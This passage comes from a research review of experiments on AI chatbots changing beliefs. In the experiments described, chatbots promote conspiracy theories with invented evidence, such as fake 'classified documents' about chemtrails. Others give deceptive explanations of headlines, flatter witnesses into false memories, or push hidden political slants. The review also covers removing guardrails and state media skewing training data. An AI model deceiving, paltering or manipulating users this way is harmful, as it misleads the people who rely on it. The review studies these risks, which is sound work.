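| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Human judges found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time | Causal for the language, but not for the role of state media |
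| 5 | Repeated the comparison with real users' questions | The same pattern | As for study 4 |
| 6 | Asked about 37 countries in English and in each country's own language | The less free the press, the more favourable the answers in the local language | Correlational |

In study 1, the overlap was greatest where the state had most interest in controlling the message. Between 3% and 24% of pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news websites, so most of the text had spread by copying. The researchers found 12 times as many matches as pages containing text copied from the Chinese Wikipedia. They also report a ratio of 41, but that counts only Wikipedia pages identified by their web address.

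Study 3 is the only one that directly tests whether training on this material changes answers. The researchers trained separate copies of a model on the scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, and on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made the model's answers more favourable to the government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The researchers added the new material at the end of training, when it probably has more influence than if mixed in from the start, so commercial models may respond less strongly.

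The judges in study 4 read translated answers, so they did not know which language each answer had come from. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 52.8% of the time, about what chance would produce. The language of the question therefore made a real difference to answers about China. But Chinese-language writing might favour China more even without state scripts, and developers may train their models differently in each language. The argument that state media caused the difference relies on combining this result with the first three studies.

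The comparison across countries has similar limits, since countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. But the researchers ruled out one possible explanation, that some languages produce friendlier answers about everything. The pattern disappeared when they used the same languages to ask about the United States and China.

The answers from commercial models in studies 4 and 5 date from November 2023 to September 2024, and those in study 6 from early 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated studies 2, 4 and 6 with the newest models available when the paper came out, and they present the new results on their companion website. The effect therefore seems to have outlasted at least one generation of models.

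These studies measured how favourable the answers were, not how many false claims they contained. An answer can be favourable to a government because it omits the government's failures, even if every stated fact is correct. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been largely unintentional, because the Chinese government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers. The effect on the model resembles that of data poisoning, but no attacker set out to cause it.

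## How far can a misleading chatbot change what people believe?

When researchers told a chatbot to argue for a conspiracy theory, belief in it rose by an average of 12 to 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100 among people who had been unsure about it. Chatbots that argued against such theories lowered belief by about as much. Audits such as NewsGuard's count false answers, so they can't measure how much those answers change what people believe.

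### A method built for debunking

The experiments with misleading chatbots reuse a method that psychologists developed to weaken false beliefs. Many psychologists thought that conspiracy theories satisfy needs, such as a wish for certainty or control, and that evidence would therefore do little to change believers' minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this by having believers talk to a chatbot that argued against their theory. Belief fell by about a fifth, and the drop lasted at least two months. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that 2,190 believers took part and that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

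The chatbot replied to the particular evidence each person gave. Two people who think the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have different reasons, such as the melting point of steel or how fast the towers fell. A chatbot can ask people which reason matters to them, which someone writing a leaflet would have to guess.

Later experiments extended the method to other beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Talking to a fact-checking chatbot lowered their confidence in those claims more than either a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Uko's *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (2026) reports that the method also works on emerging theories. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI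 to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the chatbot's use of evidence. If evidence persuades people, a chatbot that invents evidence or selects it dishonestly might persuade them too.

### The same method in reverse

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility on American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for and against it. A language model screened the descriptions and asked people to try again if they seemed to have made up their minds. Participants then rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75.

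The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send the chatbot up to ten messages and then rated the theory again. Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove its guardrails, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both studies, the system prompt allowed the chatbot to lie and make up evidence.

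| | Participants | Average change when the chatbot argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (guardrails removed) | 1,092 | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Study 2 (standard GPT-4o) | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |

The differences between the rises and the falls, and between the two studies, are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's guardrails therefore gave these participants hardly any protection.

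Participants started a little above 50 on average, so a rise of 12 to 14 points took a typical person from unsure to leaning towards the theory, but did not make most participants convinced believers. The paper expresses the rise in Study 1 as a 28% change, which readers could easily mistake for the share of people converted.

In Study 1, 16% of the people who talked to the debunking chatbot moved by 40 points or more in the intended direction, compared with 8% of those who talked to the misleading one. Small shifts were more common with the misleading chatbot. It seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to drop theirs almost entirely. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. The scale could also explain part of the gap, because someone who starts at 65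 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. With an average start of about 55, more people had room for a big fall than for a big rise.

One participant in Study 1 was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, a theory known as chemtrails. The chatbot endorsed the theory in its first message. It cited "classified documents" and laboratory tests that had supposedly found barium, aluminium and strontium in the air, and in later messages it sympathised with the participant's outrage. The participant was mildly concerned at first, but by the end said that everyone needed to stand up and demand change. Their belief rating rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after a second chatbot corrected the false claims. This is an extreme case, since more than nine in ten people in the same group moved by less than 40 points.

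### Who moved most

The effect varied with the theory. These are the average changes in Study 1 for four common subjects:

| Subject | Participants | Chatbot argued for | Chatbot argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy assassination | 178 | +13.8 | −14.3 |
| COVID-19 | 101 | +20.5 | −17.5 |
| US election manipulation | 56 | +13.6 | −5.6 |
| 9/11 as an inside job | 43 | +19.2 | −26.0 |

The smaller groups give only rough estimates. Debunking could have changed belief in election theories by anything from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 7, so the result doesn't show that such beliefs resist correction. Hopkins and colleagues had far more participants and found that debunking did work on election claims.

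In each of the first three studies, people who were already inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general responded less to debunking, relative to their response to the misleading chatbot. In the election experiments, the strongest deniers changed their minds the most. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the election experiments measured belief in the specific claim under discussion. Someone who firmly believes one claim has more room to become less convinced of it, and may not believe other conspiracy theories.

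How much people trusted AI before the conversation made no consistent difference to how far their beliefs changed. Political ideology mattered in Study 1, but that result did not recur. People who talked to the misleading chatbot also became slightly more inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed with it, while those who talked to the debunking chatbot became slightly less inclined to.

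### Misleading people with accurate facts

Participants liked the misleading chatbot better. In Study 1 they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot. They also said it had told them more that was new and found it more collaborative. Both chatbots raised trust in AI, but the misleading one raised it more, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. Study 2 gave much the same results. (One sentence in the paper's July 2026 version, which pools the studies, has the debunking chatbot rated higher. The abstract, the discussion and both of these studies say the opposite, so it is probably a slip.)

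It makes sense that participants preferred the misleading chatbot, because they had picked theories they found half believable. It encouraged a suspicion they already had, while the debunking chatbot told them to give it up. They rated the two as about equally unbiased, which suggests that they didn't notice when a chatbot had been instructed to argue for one side.

The misleading chatbot did not have to rely mainly on false statements. Costello and colleagues had an AI fact-checker with web access score each factual claim, about 40 per conversation on average, from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). In Study 1, claims from the misleading chatbot averaged 70, compared with 79 for the debunking one. In Study 2, the averages were 77 and 89. About a fifth of the misleading chatbot's claims in Study 1 scored below 40, twice the debunking chatbot's share.

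Even in the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 13.4 points in Study 1 and 9.7 in Study 2, not far below the overall averages. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. A chatbot could do this by saying, truthfully, that a US House committee concluded in 1979 that President Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy, but leaving out that a panel of scientists later rejected the sound recording behind that conclusion. A fact-checker would find no false statement.

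This comparison doesn't prove that lies add little, because some theories can be supported with more true facts than others, and those theories may also be easier to promote. In a separate study, telling the model to use only accurate claims made the misleading chatbot considerably weaker but not harmless.

### Correction and sharing

After the second rating, the researchers told everyone in the misled group that the chatbot might have deceived them. A new chatbot, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, then rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points in Study 1 and 14.6 in Study 2. Participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, by 5.8 and 3.2 points. (These figures don't quite match the rises reported earlier, probably because the researchers estimated them with different statistical models.)

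So a false belief from a chatbot can be reversed within minutes, but under conditions that would be hard to reproduce outside an experiment. The participants had just read that they had been misled and had answered questions confirming that they understood this. Some may have lowered their rating because they could tell that was the expected answer. The correcting chatbot also had access to exactly what each person had heard. If the county health department found that someone had sabotaged its chatbot's system prompt, it would first have to work out which parents had asked about vaccines, and by then some would have cancelled their appointments.

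The July 2026 version also used mock social media posts to test whether the conversations affected what people would share. Debunking a theory changed their responses to the posts far more than promoting one did. Perhaps people who find a theory more plausible after a conversation still hesitate to share it with friends, because sharing something dubious can be embarrassing. If this holds outside experiments, people misled by a chatbot would spread a theory less than the change in their private beliefs suggests. But a response to a mock post is only a rough guide to what someone would do on a real account.

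That version also added a fourth study, with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and brought the total to 3,996 participants. When comparing models, it helps to separate two probabilities, as Costello and colleagues do:

P(AI deceives a person) = P(AI acts deceptively) × P(AI persuades the person, given that it acts deceptively)

Suppose a model raises belief in a theory by 12 points when it argues for it, but refuses to argue in half of its conversations, which leave belief unchanged. Its average effect is 6 points. A model that never refuses but raises belief by only 6 points each time would have the same average. The first model would be much more dangerous if someone found a way around its refusals.

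### What the 12 to 14 points leave open

The participants were unsure by design, so the results apply best to people who, like the parent asking about the measles vaccine, haven't made up their minds. Someone who already rates a theory at 5 may be harder to persuade, and someone who rates it at 95 can't go much higher.

The experiment also had no control group that talked to a chatbot about something else. People might change their rating simply because they have spent twenty minutes thinking about the subject. Call that change m, the true effect of the misleading chatbot p, and the true effect of the debunking chatbot d. For Study 1,

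p + m = 13.7

d − m = 12.1

Belief in a theory rose 13.7 points among people who talked to the misleading chatbot and fell 12.1 points among those who talked to the debunking one. Because people were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the chatbots left the two groups about 26 points apart, but it doesn't show how much of that gap each chatbot caused. If thinking about a theory raises belief by 3 points on its own, the misleading chatbot added 10.7 points and the debunking one took away 15.1, and the two would no longer look equally powerful. The effect of thinking alone is probably small, since people who are unsure have no obvious reason to drift one way, but the claim that lies and truth persuade equally well depends on its being small.

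A bigger gap in the evidence is how long the effect lasts. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, and the misled group was then corrected. Correcting them at once was right, but it means the experiment can't show whether the new belief would have lasted a week. The two-month result from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* applies to debunking. A false belief might fade faster, because friends and news reports are more likely to contradict it, or it might last just as long if the subject never came up again.

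### One false explanation

A chatbot may not need a long conversation to mislead people. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw a verdict from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only a label, true or false, while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half of the verdicts were wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

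One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The misleading explanation called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh. These details make the claim sound researched, though they don't establish that the event existed.

A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 on the five-point scale, and a misleading explanation raised it by another 0.32. Everyone received a verdict on every headline, so these figures appear to compare wrong verdicts with correct ones. On a 0-to-100 scale, they would be about 18 and 8 points. Their total of 26 is about the same as the gap between the two groups in Study 1 of the conspiracy experiments, although here the AI wrote only a sentence or two. Conversation may still add to the effect, because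 people probably care less about a passing headline than about a theory they have chosen to discuss.

Wrong verdicts changed belief in true headlines more than in false ones. The paper reports that a wrong label lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 and that an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. A saboteur may therefore find it easier to make people distrust accurate news than to make them accept a falsehood.

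Danry and colleagues also report that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest that novelty and emotion may explain this, as they do for the spread of fake news. The limits of the rating scale could also explain it. If people's first guesses tend to be right, misleading explanations have more room to change them. For example, someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move down by only one point if the AI correctly calls it false, but up by three if the AI calls it true. The researchers had not planned this comparison, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

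When a misleading explanation did not logically support its verdict, belief in the false headline was 0.35 lower than when it did, so participants apparently noticed at least some of the bad reasoning. They were less likely to catch an explanation that followed logically from a made-up fact, because they would have had to check the fact.

General thinking skills gave no clear protection, as people who did well on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were misled about as much as others. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), found that people who said they knew more about a subject believed false headlines slightly more after a misleading explanation. They rated their own knowledge, so the result may reflect overconfidence and tells us little about real expertise.

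The earlier version also included trivia questions, and one of its printed examples has the labels reversed. It marks the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. The main results don't depend on this item, but it shows that mistakes can get into material even when researchers have checked it by hand.

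### False memories of a robbery

A chatbot can also distort people's memories of what they have seen. Memory is partly reconstructed, and psychologists have known for decades that a leading question can add details to it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot makes this worse. Elizabeth Loftus, who did much of the early research on false memories, co-wrote the paper.

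The researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop. One group then went straight to a memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these five questions was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

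The three groups got the same questions in different ways. One filled in an online form, and another answered a chatbot that only read out the questions. The third talked to a chatbot built on a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle. All four groups took the memory test that day and again a week later.

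| Average number of false memories, out of five | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot that only asked the questions | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 1.82 | 1.84 |

People who used the agreeable chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. In places, the paper misreports this as 36.4% of users being misled. The share of users who accepted at least one false detail could be much higher.

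Most of the increase in false memories did not require a language model. Leading questions on a plain form doubled the number of false memories, and having a simple chatbot ask them made no clear difference. The fairest measure of the language model's effect is the gap between the simple chatbot and the one that used a language model, which was 0.48 of a detail on the first day. The language-model chatbot had this extra effect because it agreed with people and elaborated on their mistakes. Ordinary chatbots do this more mildly when they are sycophantic, so a witness who discussed a crime with one might pick up false details even if nobody intended it.

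Chan and colleagues stress that people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot had just as many false memories a week later. But over that week, the number of false memories nearly doubled in the group that had seen no misleading questions before its first test, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 1.28 details to 0.82. The chatbot therefore caused some mistakes early that people would have made anyway as their memory of the video faded. After a week, however, the people who had talked to it were still more confident in their false memories than the other group was, and police and juries tend to believe a confident witness.

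## Can chatbots move political opinions, and does false information help them?

Chatbots have moved political opinions in experiments in the United States, Canada, Poland and Britain. The shift was about 3 points on a 100-point scale in the case where opinions were hardest to move, and around 10 points in others. The chatbots persuaded people largely by making many factual claims. Some of these claims were false, but their falsehood doesn't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive.

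### Persuading voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), had voters discuss a coming election with a chatbot that backed one of the candidates. In the American experiment, run before the 2024 presidential election, people rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris, the Democrat) to 100 (Donald Trump) before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with the chatbot about a policy or personal quality they cared about. The researchers chose the chatbot's candidate at random and told it to be respectful and to rely on facts. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where they also tested a version that had to argue without facts.

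| Election | Participants | Gap between the two chatbots' groups | Gap when the chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

Each gap is the difference in final preference between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's, so it combines the effects of both chatbots.

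The American effect may be smaller because voters had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. A result from Massachusetts fits this explanation. The state was voting on whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most people had probably read little about. Among 193 voters without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those whose chatbot argued against it.

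In all three countries, people who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than those who supported the candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, according to Bailey and Torres (2025). Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, according to Smithsonian Magazine. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more supportive, partly because they had less room to move on the scale.

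A Trump supporter who drops from 98 to 94 will still vote for Trump, so the researchers also asked whom people would choose if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump one. The chatbots also tried to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, with no clear effect.

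Bailey and Torres describe the 3.9-point shift, which came from the group that moved most, as about four times the average effect of American political advertisements. The researchers were more modest in their reply to the journal's reviewers, writing that their effects, particularly the American ones, were "not that much larger" than those of advertisements. Nature published the reviewers' reports under the draft title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

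### What was left after a month

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and estimated how much of each person's change remained. They fitted this equation:

later change = a + b × immediate change + c × starting preference

Both changes are measured from the person's first rating, and b is the share of the shift that lasted. The estimate was 0.34, or about a third. About 16% of participants did not return, and if all of them had gone back to their original view, the share would be about a quarter.

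This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the equation tracks individuals, and someone might have changed their rating for a reason unrelated to the chatbot and then kept the new rating. Directly comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. At the follow-up, the gap in candidate preference between them was about a quarter of its original size, or less than one point, and was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers correctly point out that a smaller effect is hard to detect in a smaller sample, but it remains uncertain how long the American effect lasts.

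A British experiment gives firmer evidence that such effects last. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and the remaining effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Chatbots for right-wing candidates were less accurate

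Lin and colleagues had an AI fact-checker score the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100, as in the conspiracy experiments. The pro-Trump chatbot scored much lower than the pro-Harris one. Judging from their figures, the gap was roughly 35 points in the first message but less than 10 by the end of the conversation. The chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate in Canada and Poland also made more inaccurate claims. The researchers found a similar pattern when they had 12 other models write opening messages for the American election.

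A politically biased fact-checker could produce the same result, so the researchers asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to judge a sample of 80 verdicts. On average, this balanced group agreed with every verdict, though often only mildly. A low score also doesn't always mean that a chatbot stated something false, because the fact-checker penalized opinion as well as error. One passage praising Harris for her openness received 0 because it was subjective and one-sided, and so did a passage praising Trump's integrity.

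Vargiu and Nai (2025), who reviewed the paper for Nature, suggest in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that persuasion by AI can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". A model trained on text in which one side's supporters make more false claims might well repeat more of them, but the experiments did not test where the inaccuracies came from. Both chatbots had been instructed to stick to facts.

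### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The accepted manuscript reports more than 91,000 conversations and 76,977 participants, though the participant count has since been corrected.

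Talking to a chatbot persuaded people more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, and a conversation added about 3 points or slightly more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their studies were smaller, and a 3-point advantage is easy to miss in a small sample.

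Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. How a company trains a model after the initial stage can matter more. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers estimate that a model would need more than a hundred times the computing to gain that much from size alone.

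Many people worry about chatbots tailoring their arguments to each voter, but tailoring seems to add little persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, ideology and party as well, persuasion rose by only 0.4 points on average. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no clear loss of persuasion when they stopped the chatbot from tailoring its arguments. A small effect could still matter to a campaign that reached millions of people, but the campaign would gain more by changing the chatbot's instructions.

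The most effective of eight instructions was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply asking the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well. Across the eight instructions, the more checkable claims a chatbot made, the more it persuaded, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation averaged 0.77, but with so few instructions to compare, its true value could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

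The conversations in Canada and Poland in which researchers deliberately removed facts support the same conclusion. But the instructions also prohibited counterevidence and critical thinking, and one reviewer called them "extremely lobotomizing". The chatbots may therefore have been less persuasive partly because they could no longer reason properly.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but accuracy fell when the researchers used the methods that made chatbots more persuasive.

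| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the newer GPT-4o to provide facts and evidence | The most persuasive instruction overall | 62% of claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions |
| Using the newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 points | 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply | +2.3 points | 2.2 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
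| Training a model on 9,000 persuasive conversations | No clear change | 4.9 percentage points more accurate claims |

The last two rows are for versions of Llama, Meta's openly available model. In the third row, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted which would change the person's mind most. With this addition, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without renting a model from a large company or getting past its guardrails.

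Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But pushing a given model to be more persuasive usually made it less accurate.

A likely reason is that a model soon runs out of well-established facts. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Anyone asked for 25 facts in favour of a change to parking rules would probably start with solid ones and end with doubtful ones.

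### Do the false claims do the persuading?

The most persuasive chatbots made more false claims, but that doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A chatbot that makes 25 claims may persuade people because it seems to offer a lot of evidence, with the errors as a side effect. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

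Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false information makes chatbots more persuasive by telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than under the ordinary request for facts, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on the published figures, the instruction might have lowered the effect by up to about 1.7 points or raised it by up to 0.3, so any benefit was trivial. Across all their experiments, chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account.

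The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Perhaps the model was already making many such claims, or it mostly failed to follow the instruction. A chatbot that made many more inaccurate claims might have been either more or less persuasive.

Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that false information does not make chatbots more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate than the pro-Harris one but no more persuasive, and conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than those about personality. However, the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so other differences between the conversations could have hidden an effect.

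False information probably helps a chatbot more when few accurate arguments support its position. A chatbot can find plenty of accurate arguments for or against a tax rise, so someone who wants to shift opinion on taxes may not need to lie. It can find very few for the claim that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals, and in the conspiracy experiments a truth constraint (an instruction to use only accurate claims) made the misleading chatbot less persuasive. Someone spreading a false story about a broken fridge full of spoiled vaccines has no accurate facts to use.

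Even if false claims don't make a chatbot more persuasive, people still hear them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of a campaign chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training. It would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

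### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

The chatbots in these experiments openly argued for a side. An operator could also give a chatbot a political slant and let it answer questions as if it had none.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this on 299 Americans, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats. They gave GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral instructions and told participants only that they would be using an AI model. In one task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About four in five began by asking what the subject was, much as they would with a search engine, and about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion.

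After these conversations, Democrats who had used the conservative chatbot were more favourable to conservative policies than Democrats who had used the neutral one. Republicans who had used the liberal chatbot were less favourable to those policies than Republicans who had used the neutral one. The liberal chatbot did not further increase support for policies that liberals tend to favour, because the neutral chatbot had already increased it among both Democrats and Republicans. A chatbot's explanation can apparently change opinions even when nobody has instructed the chatbot to take a side.

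In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services. They showed their plan to the chatbot, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision.

| Average change in share of budget | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 points | −2.7 points | +3.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 points | +3.4 points | −6.6 points | −1.8 points |

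These are changes from each person's first plan. Only four of the eight differences from the neutral chatbot's users were clearly larger than chance would produce: those for education in both groups, veterans among Democrats and public safety among Republicans.

The biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different things. The conservative chatbot talked about keeping citizens safe and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about a fairer society and vulnerable residents. A fact-checker might find little to correct in what either chatbot said, as with paltering.

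A writing assistant can also introduce a slant by suggesting the next few words as a person types. Someone who accepts a suggestion presents the argument as their own, which might make them more inclined to agree with it. Fisher and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed, with some experiments finding an influence and others not.

### Noticing the bias

After the tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had been biased. Of those who had used a biased one, 54% said it definitely or probably was. That figure may overstate how many noticed the bias, because people who guessed would also have said yes about half the time. Telling detection from guessing would require knowing how many users of the neutral chatbot also called it biased.

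People who reported that their chatbot was biased changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't. This is weak evidence that awareness doesn't help, because the groups were small and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to them. Some people may have noticed the bias only because their chatbot was unusually blunt, which might also have made it more persuasive. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that recognizing a chatbot's bias protects users from its influence.

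People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed to resist the chatbots' influence a little better, but the result was clearest for Democrats on conservative subjects, and most other comparisons showed a weak effect or none. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education as a possible defence. Their experiment gives a reason to test this, but it can't show that education works because they didn't teach participants about AI.

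### Would anyone have these conversations unpaid?

The participants had joined survey panels, expected to complete a task, and knew they were talking to an AI. One of Nature's reviewers objected that such people may be easier to persuade than voters in a real campaign, who can ignore a chatbot or close the window. Lin and colleagues largely accepted this and replied that getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be a major challenge, especially voters who opposed its candidate, whose views had shifted most. Their data partly support the objection, since people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade and people who were more involved in politics were harder to persuade.

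In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants earned a fixed fee and could stop after two exchanges, but on average they continued for seven exchanges and nine minutes. This suggests that people will carry on with a political conversation once they are in one. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would start one, which the researchers call a critical bottleneck. The study's results barely changed when the researchers weighted the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education.

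The experiments could also understate the effect. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put them on their guard. The operator of a slanted chatbot would give no warning and wouldn't need anyone to agree to a political debate, because users start the conversation, for example by asking what covenant marriage is. Fisher and colleagues came closest to that situation, but they too paid their participants and chose the topics, so they could not measure how often people bring such questions to a chatbot themselves.

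## Do false answers change what people learn and the health decisions they make?

In one experiment, learners reported only about 15% of the errors that researchers had planted in a tutoring chatbot, and those who encountered the errors scored less than half as well on practice problems. In health, there is much better evidence about people's stated intentions than about their actual behavior.

### Errors in a statistics tutor

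In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors in the material. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that 177 college students and adult learners used it while working through practice problems. They could check its replies with an online textbook or a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage its use.

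Learners who saw errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. The researchers describe the setting as quasi-experimental, which usually means that people were not assigned to groups entirely at random. Still, other differences between the groups would have to be very large to explain a gap of about 35 percentage points.

The gap shows that people used the false information, but not how much of it they continued to believe. Someone who copies a wrong formula from a chatbot will get the problem wrong whether or not they remember the formula the next day. A later test without the chatbot would be a better measure of learning. The 15% figure measures reporting, so it may miss people who noticed an error but didn't press the button.

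Many learners checked a reply only if it contradicted what they already knew. This works badly for beginners, who may not know anything that contradicts a false statement. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. People who trusted it less correctly reported more of its errors, while non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience reported fewer. Scores fell further among people who knew less about statistics. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests that teachers might wait to introduce chatbots until students have learned the basics.

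### When wrong feedback did less harm

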